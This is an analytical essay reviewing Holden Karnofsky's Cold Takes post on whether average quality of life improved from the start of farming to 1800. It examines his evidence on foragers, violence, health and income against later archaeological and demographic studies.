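# Holden Karnofsky's "Did life get better during the pre-industrial era? (Ehhhh)"

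## What the post asks, how it measures and what it answers

Holden Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era? (Ehhhh)* is a blog post about whether the average person's life improved between the start of farming, around 10,000 BCE, and about 1800, when the Industrial Revolution began to bring rapid, clear gains. Its answer is tentative. Life probably got worse when people took up farming. There is too little data to judge the next several thousand years. Some things got better, at least in Europe, after about 1300.

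Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Karnofsky published the post on his blog, Cold Takes, on 30 November 2021. The blog's index gives the day but not the year. The year comes from *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* (Karnofsky, 2021), an Effective Altruism Forum thread for reader replies, where his placeholder for the post is dated 30 November 2021. He generally put up a placeholder shortly before the post itself. The post closed the series "Has Life Gotten Better?", which had begun on 5 October. Earlier pieces had covered the last two centuries, the lives of foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering)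 and the long-run record of violence, which left the period from the first farms to the first factories for this one.

### The question

The series followed from a one-table summary of human history, which Karnofsky presented in *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*. There he distinguished empowerment from well-being. Empowerment is people's wealth and technical ability to do what they want, and it includes the advance of science and technology. Well-being covers health, safety, fulfillment and the like. He pointed out that empowerment could rise while well-being fell. He also said that he is no expert historian, and that he would next try to draw a single curve of the average person's quality of life over time.

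Karnofsky's complaint about existing charts of progress was that most start too late. For *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the introduction to the series, he noted the starting date of every figure in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues the world has improved. Of the 73 figures, 6 start before 1700. Only one starts before 1300, and it shows the size of the world economy, a measure of empowerment. He did not fault the book for this, because its subject is the period since the Enlightenment, but he thought it could leave readers with a skewed picture.

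Karnofsky also searched the website Our World in Data for indicators that reach back before 1300. He says he found six, though his list has seven entries. Child mortality, human height and English deaths in military conflicts all look flat before 1700. Income per person rose slightly, manuscript production rose from around 1100, and the price of light fell a little between 1300 and 1500. Deaths from violence are the only measure of welfare that appears to have improved. This short list suggests that capabilities and welfare may not have risen together.

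Karnofsky asks whether improvement is "a very deep, robust pattern", perhaps because life tends to get better as people accumulate knowledge, or "a potentially unstable fact" about an unusual few centuries. The difference matters for anyone who expects further technical progress to bring benefits because it always has. The post ends with a link to his essay on "rowing" (speeding up science, technology and growth in general) and "steering" (acting on specific foreseen futures).

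### Sixteen properties and a preference for consistent counting

Karnofsky knew of no academic review that traced the average person's quality of life across all of history, so he assembled his own evidence. In the second post of the series, *Has life gotten better?: the post-industrial era*, he said he would rely mainly on systematic data, meaning figures gathered by applying one consistent set of rules to different periods or places.

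That rule excludes much of what people normally read about the past, including diaries and historians' portraits of an age. He gives three reasons. Such material is so open to interpretation that readers tend to find their own worldview in it. Past lives were also more varied than anyone today can readily imagine, which makes it easy to romanticize or demonize an era on thin evidence. And it would take years of study, perhaps a lifetime, to understand a single twenty-year period in one region well enough to compare it with the present. With systematic data, readers can check his work and see that everyone is looking at the same evidence.

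Karnofsky judges quality of life by looking at many things at once, rather than happiness alone. Data on happiness are scarce, especially over long periods, and relying only on happiness would have committed him to a contested philosophical position. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Hedonism counts only feelings such as pleasure and pain. Desire theories count whether people get what they want. Objective list theories count certain goods, such as close relationships or an understanding of the world, even for someone who does not care about them. Karnofsky finds each theory unsatisfactory alone and prefers a mix of all three. He can imagine pleasant lives, and lives in which every desire is satisfied, that he would not call well lived, but he also finds it strange to define well-being entirely by a list.

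Karnofsky brainstormed a list of 16 properties, drawing on a few sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and his own earlier reading of utopian literature. In this series, "quality of life" means how the average person fares on that list. He sorted the properties by how measurable they are and judged them separately for the last two centuries and the pre-industrial era. The table summarizes both sets of judgments.

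| Property | How measurable | 10,000 BCE to 1800 | Last two centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Well | Very unclear | Improved |
| Hunger | Well | Little improvement, if any | Improved |
| Physical health | Well | Child mortality flat; life expectancy likely rose at some point | Improved |
| Violence | Well | Worse with settled life, better later | Improved, with caveats |
| Mental health | Partly | Unknown | Mostly flat, limited data |
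| Substance abuse | Partly | Probably somewhat worse after farming, then unclear | Worse since 1990, no earlier data |
| Discrimination | Partly | Probably worse with settled life; better after 1700, at least in Europe | Improved |
| Treatment of children | Partly | Unknown | Improved, spotty data |
| Time use | Partly | Unknown | Improved, spotty data |
| Self-assessed well-being | Partly | Unknown | Improved, spotty data |
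| Education and literacy | Partly | Better since at least the 1500s | Improved |
| Friendship and community | Partly | Unknown | No worse, perhaps better |
| Freedom | Hardly | Probably worse with farming, then mostly unclear | Improved, spotty data |
| Romantic relationships | Hardly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Job satisfaction | Hardly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meaning and fulfillment | Hardly | Unknown | Unknown |

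Eight of the 16 rows in Karnofsky's table read "Unknown" for the pre-industrial era, compared with 3 for the last two centuries. Even that count understates the gaps in the older period, since the poverty entry is "very unclear" and he describes the substance abuse entry as just a guess. Every property he ranks as easy to measure has an assessment, while happiness, mental health, friendship and meaning are all "Unknown". Karnofsky openly accepts these gaps, and the rule that produces them does keep him from picking convenient anecdotes. But his overall verdict on twelve thousand years therefore depends mostly on physical condition, killings and formal status, and hardly at all on how people felt about their lives.

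The list covers humans only. Karnofsky thinks a chart for animals would probably look very different, because he regards the rise of factory farming in the 20th and 21st centuries as a massive step backward. He left animals out of the overall charts because the total for all sentient beings would be too hard to judge.

### The answer, period by period

Karnofsky's first period is the Neolithic Revolution, the start and spread of farming from about 10,000 BCE. He divides forager societies into two kinds, which he concedes is a simplification. Nomadic/egalitarian societies move from place to place and have little formal hierarchy, although relations between the sexes may be bad. Sedentary/nonegalitarian societies stay in one place and have formal rank and sometimes slavery. Karnofsky argues that early farmers lived much like sedentary foragers, so the spread of farming moved most of humanity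 into hierarchical societies. This change increased slavery and perhaps doubled the violent death rate (deaths from violence per 100,000 people per year), and he could identify no clear early benefit for the average person.

Karnofsky offers this as a guess for which there are "some good reasons", and in the introduction to the series he says he is "certainly not confident" of it. It is the post's boldest claim, but he says he bases it largely on impressions from his reading, because the studies he found do not cleanly separate nomadic from settled societies. Those impressions are closer to the kind of evidence his method was supposed to replace.

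He calls the next period, from the rise of farming to about 1300 CE, the mystery period. He sees no clear trend in quality of life during it and says that we know very little. Researchers can learn about the earliest humans from skeletons and from foragers living today, and they can estimate homicide rates from about 1300 onward using court records from a few European countries. He found neither kind of evidence in usable form for the thousands of years in between, and he is puzzled that so few papers draw conclusions from the skeletons of that time. Incomes seem to have risen at some point before about the year 0, then stalled for roughly a thousand years. He guesses that the extra income did people some good, but finds it "quite plausible" that they grew richer and more powerful without becoming better off.

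He is more hopeful about 1300 to 1800. European homicide rates fell steeply from the start of the records, incomes grew faster than before, and a wave of governments banned torture, which his text dates to the 17th century and his table to the 1700s. He concludes that any pre-industrial improvement in violence, nutrition and life expectancy probably happened mostly in these centuries, but adds that this is "of course just a guess". He is sure only that everyday homicide fell, in Europe from about 1300 and in the American colonies in the 1600s. Wars and massacres may have offset some or all of that gain.

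Karnofsky is firmer about the years after 1800. He thinks life is now better than it has ever been, including before farming.

### How he drew the chart

The best-known feature of the series is a chart of average quality of life with long smooth stretches. Karnofsky explains that the line is smooth where he has no data on the ups and downs, and he warns against concluding that quality of life was constant for ten thousand years.

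The horizontal axis shows the cumulative number of people ever born instead of years, so periods with more births take up more of the chart. A first version by calendar year was useless because the era before farming filled nearly the whole width. The original chart went back 3 million years. After Karnofsky found an error that had made his population figures too low, he moved the start to 300,000 years ago, partly because he trusted the earliest figures least.

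He mostly used the logarithm of world income per person for the height of the line, so each doubling of income counts the same. Income alone would have shown no fall when farming began, so he added a bonus for nomadic/egalitarian life, which he counted as equivalent to a fourfold income. He assumed that 75% of people lived that way before 10,000 BCE, the midpoint of a 50% to 100% range based on disagreements among his sources.

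Suppose income was 500 dollars a year per person both before and after the change to farming. The chart then counts the earlier income as 2,000 dollars. In base-10 logarithms, the line falls from 3.30 before farming to 2.70 once the bonus is gone. The drop is the logarithm of 4, about 0.60, and would be the same for any starting income.

The share of people who were nomadic foragers would also have dropped quickly. Karnofsky assumed that all net population growth after 10,000 BCE took place in farming societies, and he cites estimates of about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and about 10 million by 7,000 BCE. Three million nomadic foragers would have made up 75% of the population in 10,000 BCE but only 30% in 7,000 BCE.

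The size of the bonus also determines how long the bad times last. Karnofsky's approximate figures put income growth at less than 15% in all of history before 500 BCE, zero from then until 1000 CE, about 20% by 1300 and about another 20% by 1700. Together, these make people in 1700 at most 1.7 times as rich as the first farmers. A line that fell by a factor of four could not have recovered by then, though it would have recovered before 1700 if he had chosen a factor of 1.4.

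Karnofsky calls the fourfold figure "somewhat arbitrary". He chose it to place forager life above early farming life but still solidly below life today, because that is what he believes. The fall at the start of farming and the ranking of foragers below the present are therefore judgments he built into the chart. The chart fairly represents his view but is not evidence for it.

### What would change his mind

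Karnofsky can easily imagine changing his mind "pretty quickly and dramatically", and he names findings that would make him do so. If the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy proved reliable, he might conclude that health had improved slowly through nearly all of history, and he would again expect more wealth and technology to make life better by default. If settled, hierarchical societies were found to be common before farming, the distant past would look worse than he now thinks, which would also support the view that life has steadily improved. If new data, for example on happiness, showed that foragers lived better than people do today, he could conclude that scientific and technological progress has been a net loss so far. Better data on slavery and on institutionalized discrimination, for example against women or ethnic minorities, could make his curve very different and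 more chaotic.

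## Whether farming made life worse

Karnofsky's case against early farming is that most people had been nomadic, that farming moved them into settled, ranked societies where life was more violent and less free, and that nothing early on clearly made up for this.

In Karnofsky's rough account, settled societies are more likely to be ranked because people who regularly move camp cannot accumulate much wealth. The anthropologist Robert Kelly, whose book *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers* is Karnofsky's main source on foragers, adds other causes of ranking, including stored food, population pressure and barriers that stop people from moving away. Premodern farming societies seem to have had most of these features, which is one reason Karnofsky expects nearly all of them to have been ranked.

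### How many early people were nomadic

Kelly thinks it is reasonable to assume that ranked societies developed after egalitarian ones. On the northwest coast of North America, the best-known home of ranked foragers, he dates slavery to about 1500 BCE, long after farming had begun elsewhere. In *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, Lee (2018) similarly regards small, mobile, egalitarian groups as the closest match to ancient foragers. Lee began fieldwork with the !Kung (also called the Ju/'hoansi) of the Kalahari Desert in 1963.

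Steven Pinker disagrees in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, his 2011 history of violence. He argues that recent nomads survived as foragers only because they lived on land nobody else wanted, while earlier foragers also occupied rich valleys and rivers that could support settled life. The economist Samuel Bowles likewise thought that foragers in resource-rich areas were probably settled for at least part of the year. Neither gives a number. Karnofsky takes them to mean that something like 50% of earlier foragers were nomadic, and takes Kelly and Lee to mean that nearly all were, so his range is 50% to 100%. He found no systematic count and doubts that archaeology could provide one.

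If nomads start at 75% of humanity, the midpoint of Karnofsky's range, his population model has them falling to 30% by 7,000 BCE. A starting share of 50% would give 20%, and 100% would give 40%. Nomads end up in the minority in every case, but the number of people affected varies a great deal, because their share falls by 30 percentage points at the low end of the range and by 60 at the high end.

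The dates are less certain than the direction of the change. *Violence Before Agriculture*, a 2023 report by Thomson and Halstead researched for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, places the first domesticated plants in the Middle East around 9,000 BCE. Farming then took thousands of years to spread, so foragers must account for some of the population growth that the model assigns to farmers. Karnofsky accepts that the number of foragers probably grew, but he expects that enough of them took up farming to offset this growth.

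Less than a year after the post, Singh and Glowacki (2022) raised a more basic challenge in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*. They argued that researchers should replace the "nomadic-egalitarian model" with a "diverse histories model", in which societies between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago ranged from small and mobile to large, settled and stratified, with inherited status.

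They argue that recent foragers are a poor guide to ancient ones. Farmers and states long ago took over places such as the Nile valley, where early foragers could have lived well. Contact with outsiders also changed the foragers who remained. Observers of the !Kung reported that leadership had once been inherited and held only by men, and that named groups had held rights to land. After Bantu herders and farmers moved into !Kung territory in the 1920s, local leaders lost much of their role. The !Kung, whom anthropologists most often use as a model of ancient equality, may therefore have become more equal quite recently.

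Singh and Glowacki also reviewed evidence on non-farming peoples from 34 world regions and on 27 archaeological sites from the African Middle Stone Age. They found that foragers reliably form settled or unequal societies where food is dense, rich and predictable. People were already exploiting such places, especially coasts, by about 120,000 years ago, so Singh and Glowacki see little reason to doubt that people formed such societies there. Here they infer what ancient foragers were like from recent ones, which is the kind of reasoning they criticize in others, although they draw on a much wider range of peoples.

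Direct traces of early settled foragers are rare. Thomson and Halstead cite the archaeologist Brian Hayden, who found no significant signs of rank, storage or large settlements anywhere before about 40,000 years ago, and some in Europe after that. At Sungir in Russia, three people were buried about 32,000 years ago with some 9,000 ivory beads. Each bead would have taken about an hour to carve, though archaeologists dispute what such finds imply about rank. Rising seas may have covered settlements on ancient coasts. But settled people usually leave more behind than nomads, and Thomson and Halstead conclude that most people before farming were probably nomadic. *The economics of early inequality* describes "broad agreement" that almost everyone lived in small mobile bands 15,000 years ago, with settled foraging becoming important in southwest Asia over the next two thousand years.

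Some societies may not fit either category, and Karnofsky's 75% figure doesn't account for people who lived both ways within a year. Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the childhood of man*, propose that Ice Age foragers deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality, often with the seasons. Some Arctic peoples did something similar in recent times, spending summers in small mobile camps and winters in large villages.

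On this evidence, it is still more likely than not that most people were nomadic just before farming, but Karnofsky seems too confident at the upper end of his range. Singh and Glowacki do not estimate the nomadic share. If only 25% of people had been nomadic in 10,000 BCE, the model would give 10% by 7,000 BCE, and the average person would have lived in a ranked society before anyone farmed. Karnofsky partly allows for this by placing the change "around or before" the Neolithic Revolution, but the earlier it happened, the less of it he can blame on farming.

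### Rank, slavery and the position of women

Karnofsky uses "hierarchy" to mean that a leader has lasting power over others. Kelly contrasts this with the "rabbit boss" of the Shoshone in western North America, who led because he was good at one task and had no authority outside it. Every mention Karnofsky came across of slavery among foragers concerned settled, ranked societies, especially those of the northwest coast. Slavery also seems to have existed in most early farming states, such as ancient Egypt.

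The first states in Mesopotamia and Egypt had arisen by about 5,000 years ago, according to *The economics of early inequality*. That is some seven thousand years after Karnofsky's starting date, so slavery in Egypt reveals little about the first farming villages. For those, he relies on their similarity to settled foragers and on the fact that scholars usually group farmers with ranked societies. It seems likely that farming eventually led to more slavery, but the idea that it did so early is a guess.

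Equality among nomadic foragers also had limits, especially for women. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky reports that most recent forager societies seem to have had no possibility of female leaders and gave women little or no say in the band's affairs. Kelly suggests one reason is that men do not bear or breastfeed children, so they are better placed to win prestige by giving away prized food. Among the Tiwi of northern Australia, whom Karnofsky counts as nomadic and egalitarian, older men had so many wives that almost no man married before 30. Karnofsky presents no data on whether farming made relations between the sexes better or worse.

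Karnofsky also does not argue that farming reduced people's leisure, a common complaint about it. The best-known figure for the !Kung, a working week of 12 to 19 hours, covers only time spent finding food. When Kelly adds cooking, toolmaking, childcare and carrying water, the total exceeds 40 hours.

### Whether violence doubled

Karnofsky presents his evidence on killing in *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*. He began with 30 societies for which Our World in Data lists violent death rates, and could identify only three as nomadic foragers. The Murngin of northern Australia had 330 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year, the Tiwi had 160 and the !Kung had 42. Their median is 160, compared with 420 for all 30 societies. In another comparison, violence caused about 7% of deaths among nomadic foragers and 15% in the wider set. From these figures he estimates,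 "with low confidence", that settled life roughly doubled the violent death rate.

The estimate deserves low confidence. It is the median of three societies, which is the figure for just one of them, the Tiwi. Karnofsky traced that figure to a passage about the decade from 1893 to 1903, when feuds killed at least sixteen men aged 25 to 45. He worries that the decade was unusually violent. Sixteen deaths in ten years in a population of 1,000 would give a rate of exactly 160 per 100,000 people per year, so the estimate may come from that one count. The Murngin figure is no more reliable. Thomson and Halstead found that the anthropologist who compiled it had counted 100 war deaths over twenty years, felt sure he had missed some, and doubled the total.

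The wider set is also a poor test of the effect of settlement, because many of the societies in it farmed. Lee made this complaint about a similar list in Pinker's book, where 12 of the 27 stateless societies were farmers in or near New Guinea and at most five resembled nomadic foragers. Lee does acknowledge violence among foragers. He and his colleagues documented about 25 killings among the !Kung over 50 years, a homicide rate he compares to those of Chicago and Detroit.

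*Violence Before Agriculture* improves on this evidence by comparing foragers directly with farmers. Thomson and Halstead took published rates of violent death for recent foragers and kept only the societies that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm had judged most similar to people living 45,000 to 15,000 years ago, which left eight. Their median was 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year, with rates from 6.6 among the Hadza of Tanzania to 330 among the Murngin. The median for small-scale farming societies was 595.

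For direct evidence from the past, Thomson and Halstead reworked a large collection of skeletons that Gómez and colleagues had published in 2016, sorting many of the sites by whether the people had farmed. Signs of a violent death appeared on 265 of 13,732 forager skeletons (1.9%) and 646 of 12,477 early farmer skeletons (5.2%). True rates must have been higher. Thomson and Halstead guess that 20% of killings left no mark on the bones, and that decay later hid the evidence for 30% of the remaining victims. Dividing by 0.8 and then by 0.7 raises the farmers' rate to about 9.2%, and a similar correction raises the foragers' rate to 3.4%, so the ratio between them barely changes.

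The table compares these results with Karnofsky's. The last row is calculated from Thomson and Halstead's counts, using only skeletons from the past 11,700 years.

| Comparison | Foragers | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nomadic societies and all 30 societies, deaths per 100,000 a year | 160 | 420 | 2.6 |
| Eight forager societies and small-scale farmers, deaths per 100,000 a year | 124 | 595 | 4.8 |
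| All forager and early-farmer skeletons, share with signs of violent death | 1.9% | 5.2% | 2.7 |
| The same, outside the Americas | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.6 |

The American skeletons strongly affect the comparison. Just over half of the forager skeletons come from central California, where few show signs of violent death. There are only 752 American farmers, but 209 of them died violently, including 123 of the 199 people at three sites in the Southwest. Without the Americas, early farmers still look more violent than foragers, but only by a factor of 1.6. Karnofsky's "about double" falls within the wide range of these estimates.

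Thomson and Halstead agree with Karnofsky that violence rose, but the skeletal evidence they cite casts doubt on his view that settled life caused the rise. In Japan, the Jomon foragers were unusually settled for about nine thousand years, yet only 0.9% of their skeletons show signs of a violent death. At Nahal Oren in Israel, where foragers had also settled, 5 out of 400 skeletons show such signs. Thomson and Halstead instead blame war between farming communities. Nomads have no food stores or fixed homes to defend, so they can leave more easily when threatened. If settled foragers were often as peaceful as nomads, the rise in violence does not depend on how many early people were nomadic, which strengthens Karnofsky's case that violence rose.

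War is probably older than farming. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, argues that small-scale war came before both farming and settlement. He defines war as a coalition from one group killing members of another, so an occasional raid counts. Early foragers could have fought wars by this definition and still have had much lower death rates than farmers.

None of the eight forager rates appears to include infanticide, which Thomson and Halstead say may have been the most common form of killing among foragers. Early farmers practiced it too, and nobody has comparable figures. Thomson and Halstead call the evidence from both skeletons and studies of living peoples "very unreliable". Neither is an expert in archaeology, though one has a master's degree in anthropology. Pinker reviewed their work and expected it to become the standard reference, but he did not accept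 every conclusion. Thomson and Halstead thank Karnofsky for his comments and materials, so their report is not wholly independent of him.

### Whether better health made up for it

Karnofsky found no sign in child deaths or height that farming quickly made people healthier, a gain that might have made it worthwhile despite the violence. In his average of figures for recent foragers, about 20% of children died before their first birthday and 35% before age 15. In another collection of forager data, the figures are 27% and 49%. He thinks the rates in more recent pre-industrial societies were similar.

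Height is a rough guide to childhood nutrition, though it also depends on ancestry. Karnofsky puts the average man at 160 to 168 centimeters before farming, and the average later European man at 164 to 169. The ranges overlap, and one of his sources argues that Europeans were unusually tall for the time. In a longer European record from a 2019 paper he quotes, men averaged about 174 centimeters in the early Upper Paleolithic, over 40,000 years ago, then about 164 shortly before farming and 167 by the Bronze Age. On those figures, the big fall in height came before farming.

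These comparisons mostly leave out the early farmers, who matter most to this question. Karnofsky compares foragers with Europeans who lived thousands of years after the first farmers. If the two groups look alike, farming had brought little lasting gain by the later date, but health could have fallen and recovered in between, or risen and fallen back. There is no clear early benefit partly because early data is lacking.

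Karnofsky's argument is most open to challenge on life expectancy. He relies on a 2007 study by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, which found that recent foragers had about the same death rates at each age as people in Sweden in the 1750s. Life expectancy at birth was around 35 years in both groups. If ancient foragers lived as long as recent ones, thousands of years of farming had not raised life expectancy by the 18th century, even in Sweden.

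Studies of prehistoric skeletons give a much lower figure, closer to 20 years. Gurven and Kaplan doubt it because, by age 45, the death rates estimated from skeletons are more than seven times those of recent foragers. That gap is wider than the one between foragers and captive chimpanzees. Ancient people cannot have differed that much genetically from people today, so Gurven and Kaplan conclude that the samples are skewed, or that the methods for estimating deaths at older ages are faulty. They suggest using data on living foragers to correct the estimates.

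That is a good reason to distrust the lowest figures, but it does not show that ancient foragers lived to 35 on average. A 1977 paper on skeletons from Ohio, which Karnofsky also quotes, suggests that both sets of figures could be right. Recent foragers have been exposed to many new diseases by contact with outsiders. If these diseases kill the weakest children, the survivors will be hardier and have a lower death rate as adults.

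The dispute over prehistoric life expectancy could reverse Karnofsky's conclusion. World life expectancy was about 29 in 1810, so if prehistoric people lived only 20 years on average, health improved at some point before industrialization. Gurven and Kaplan mention a common view that early farming raised life expectancy from between 15 and 20 years to about 25. Karnofsky gives this claim little weight because the studies they cite seemed, when he checked them, to cover only people from well before farming.

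Suppose life expectancy did rise from 20 to 25. In a population of constant size, the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so deaths would have fallen by 1,000 per 100,000 people, from 5,000 to 4,000. Added violence accounts for fewer deaths than that, 260 per 100,000 on Karnofsky's medians and 471 on Thomson and Halstead's, and the new life expectancy would already include them. To maintain that farming made life worse, Karnofsky would then have to argue that slavery and hierarchy outweighed living a quarter longer.

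## From the first farmers to 1800: richer, but better off?

Even if early farming made life worse, the wealth of farming societies could eventually have improved the average person's life. Karnofsky thinks wealth clearly did this in the last few centuries. He finds it plausible that for most of the time before that, empowerment rose but quality of life did not. For example, a society could learn to build aqueducts while its children kept dying at the same rate.

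The usual explanation of how this could last for thousands of years comes from Thomas Malthus, an English economist who wrote around 1800. When better techniques let people grow more food, more of their children survived, and the population grew until each person had about as much to eat as before.

### How much richer people became

Karnofsky takes his income figures from a series based on the Maddison Project, a collection of historical estimates. Most of the growth before 1700 came in two rises of about 20% each, one between 1000 and 1300 and the other between 1300 and 1700. Together they raised average income by 44% in 700 years, or roughly 0.05% a year. At that pace, income rose by less than 3% in 50 years, which people living at the time would not have noticed amid the changes from good and bad harvests.

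These estimates are rough. Most studies of real incomes compare recorded wages with the price of a fixed set of goods, such as food, soap, linen and lamp oil, and Karnofsky found it hard to tell in what sense ancient incomes had risen. Other series also differ from his on when incomes grew. World income per person fell between 1000 and 1300 in the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, but grew by a fifth in Karnofsky's series.

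### Roman houses and Roman bones

There was no net growth between 500 BCE and 1000 CE, but there was a boom and then a collapse within that period, at least around the Mediterranean. Karnofsky's source is *The Measure of Civilization*, in which the historian Ian Morris estimates how much energy each person obtained from food, fuel and raw materials. Morris argues that this figure rose strongly in the Mediterranean during the first millennium BCE, peaked sometime between 100 BCE and 200 CE, and then fell.

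His evidence is mostly physical. The number of shipwrecks, a rough measure of sea trade, rises and falls with lead pollution in dated deposits in Spain. By the first centuries CE, typical Roman houses were bigger than classical Greek ones, and good drains, roofs and foundations had spread far down the social scale. One dump in Rome, Monte Testaccio, contains the remains of 25 million pots that carried about 200 million gallons of olive oil. Between 200 and 700, people replaced large stone and brick houses with smaller ones of wood and clay, and sewers and aqueducts stopped working.

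It is much less clear that Romans were healthier than the people before or after them. In the Our World in Data charts Karnofsky reproduces, infant and child mortality looks flat from about 400 BCE, and height in Europe from around the year 0. According to several papers he found, life expectancy in ancient Rome was perhaps between 20 and 30 years, and little more can be said. Olive oil must have improved some diets, but his impression is that foragers ate more meat than most Romans. Morris himself thinks that for most of history people had few ways to turn extra fuel and materials into extra food.

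Skeletons offer a more direct test of Roman health. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) uses skeletal data on some 10,000 people from all periods and regions of Roman history. It tracks a score that summarizes the skeletal measurements, rather than estimates of each person's height. The score fell until the first century CE and improved afterward, and it was lower when population was higher. The paper concludes that Romans "paid a health price for their material wealth".

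That goes further than Karnofsky, who guessed that higher incomes did people some good. It also supports his distinction between the two kinds of progress, since physical health worsened during the centuries when, according to Morris, the Mediterranean grew rich. The timing doesn't match exactly, because health began to recover while the empire was still prosperous.

The centuries after Rome's fall fit the same pattern in some places. Richard Steckel and colleagues, cited in *Bioarcheological Perspectives on the Timing of Adolescence in Rural Avar‐Age Austria*, compared several signs of disease in European skeletons. They found better health in the early Middle Ages than in the Roman Empire or the late Middle Ages, probably because fewer people lived in towns. Milan, which remained a city, shows no such gain. *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years* found slightly higher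 average frailty in early medieval skeletons than in Roman ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

England offers a test of Karnofsky's guess that most pre-industrial gains in health came after 1300. *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* looked for signs of childhood malnutrition in teeth. It found more of them in people from 1200 to 1250 than in people from the two centuries before, and fewer after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348. Earlier work on some of the same London cemeteries found that men's height fell before the plague and rose after it. This evidence fits Karnofsky's date but gives little support to the idea that knowledge improves life. Health probably improved because the plague left more land and food for each survivor, which is the explanation Malthus would have given.

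### The case that life was flat before 1800

A chart by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, is a main source of the view that life stayed the same for millennia and then suddenly improved. The chart, published in 2017 in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, plots six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. The table shows what each line is based on before 1800.

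| Measure | Basis of the line before 1800 |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Muehlhauser's own line, rising slowly between 25 and 30 years |
| Income per person | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Muehlhauser's own line; detailed estimates begin in 1820 |
| Energy obtained per person | Morris's estimates for the leading societies of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Morris's estimates for the same societies |
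| Share of people living in a democracy | Set at zero, because the dataset begins in 1800 |

Muehlhauser concluded that the gains since industrialization are far larger than any earlier change. Average life expectancy may have changed by about 5 years before 1800, and it rose by about 36 years afterward. Income per person stayed between $90 and $200 in 1990 prices until 1800 and reached $6,539 by 2000.

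Karnofsky agrees about the size of the modern gains, but he wants to know whether life was getting better or worse before they began. A chart scaled to fit a 36-year gain in life expectancy makes a 5-year gain look negligible, yet an increase from 25 to 30 years would have made the average life a fifth longer. Muehlhauser's chart also begins in 1000 BCE, too late to include any fall in quality of life when farming spread.

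The chart is weakest as evidence about welfare. Income, energy and war-making capacity all measure what Karnofsky calls empowerment. The other three measures come closer to quality of life, but Muehlhauser had no worldwide data on them from before 1800, as he acknowledges. He also left out height because he could not estimate it confidently worldwide, gave up an attempt to chart slavery, and found no long-run measure of happiness or social life. Where Muehlhauser drew a plausible line, Karnofsky mostly wrote "unclear" or "unknown", which describes the evidence better.

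### Violence in the mystery period

Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology, but stronger armies can also kill more people. Karnofsky had no homicide rates from before the 13th century, and his figures for deaths in wars and atrocities start in the 5th century BCE. Archaeologists have since supplied some of the missing data.

In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) compiled data on 3,539 skeletons from seven countries, including Turkey, Iraq and Iran. They looked for weapon wounds and for skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, since accidents usually injure the head below it. They found such injuries on 323 skeletons, or 9.1%.

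The rate was low while farming spread, then peaked between about 4,500 and 3,300 BCE, when the first cities and early forms of the state appeared. It fell over the next 1,800 years and rose again between 1,500 and 400 BCE, a period of drought, state collapse and imperial conquest. The earlier rise and fall remained when Baten and colleagues controlled for climate, iron weapons, horses and population. The timing of the later rise is less certain because only 65 skeletons date from between 1,550 and 1,200 BCE.

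This complicates the claim that settling down to farm doubled the rate of violent death. Baten and colleagues report almost identical injury rates for the region's last foragers and its early farmers, although 1,078 of the 1,186 skeletons in that combined group come from Turkey. Early farmers elsewhere were more violent. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports skull injuries in an average of about 11% of people across six regions, ranging from 7.4% in France to 16.9% in Denmark. Some of the injured survived, and some injuries may have been accidents, so neither study gives a rate of violent death.

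Baten and colleagues link the long decline in violence to stronger states, which by then had courts, written laws and protected trade. They also think these states directed some of the aggression at foreign enemies. Inequality kept rising as violence fell, so the average person may have become safer but relatively poorer.

Evidence from South America casts doubt on whether states had much effect on violence. In *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used nearly 8,000 skeletons spanning 10,000 years in the Central Andes to train a machine-learning model to predict who had escaped violent injury. On the coast, the predicted chance of escaping such injury was about 82% when population density was low and 70% when it was high. Whether people lived under a state made almost no difference. People were also more likely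 to escape injury when the climate was stable, even if average conditions were poor for farming.

The model is only moderately accurate. Given one coastal skeleton with a violent injury and one without, it would correctly identify the injured one about two times in three. McCool and colleagues also call their finding about states tentative, because their measure of political organization is coarse. But violence in both regions rose and fell several times, and neither record shows a steady decline as technology advanced.

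### Fewer murders, larger massacres

In his 2015 GiveWell essay *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, Karnofsky cites European averages, drawn mostly from court records, of 32 homicides per 100,000 people per year in the 13th and 14th centuries, 41 in the 15th, 19 in the 16th and 3.2 in the 18th. In his later post he dates the decline from about 1300, but these averages fall only after the 15th century. He suspects that the 15th-century rise reflects better record-keeping. Even so, the drop of about 90% by the 18th century is the clearest improvement in the pre-industrial record.

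Deaths from war and atrocity, by contrast, rose. Karnofsky updated his analysis in *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, using the writer Matthew White's list of history's hundred deadliest events. He spread each death toll evenly over the years the event lasted, added up the deaths in each century, and converted the total into a yearly rate per 100,000 people. For example, White attributes 66 million deaths to the Second World War. That is 26 deaths per 100,000 people per year when averaged over the whole 20th century and a world population of about 2.5 billion.

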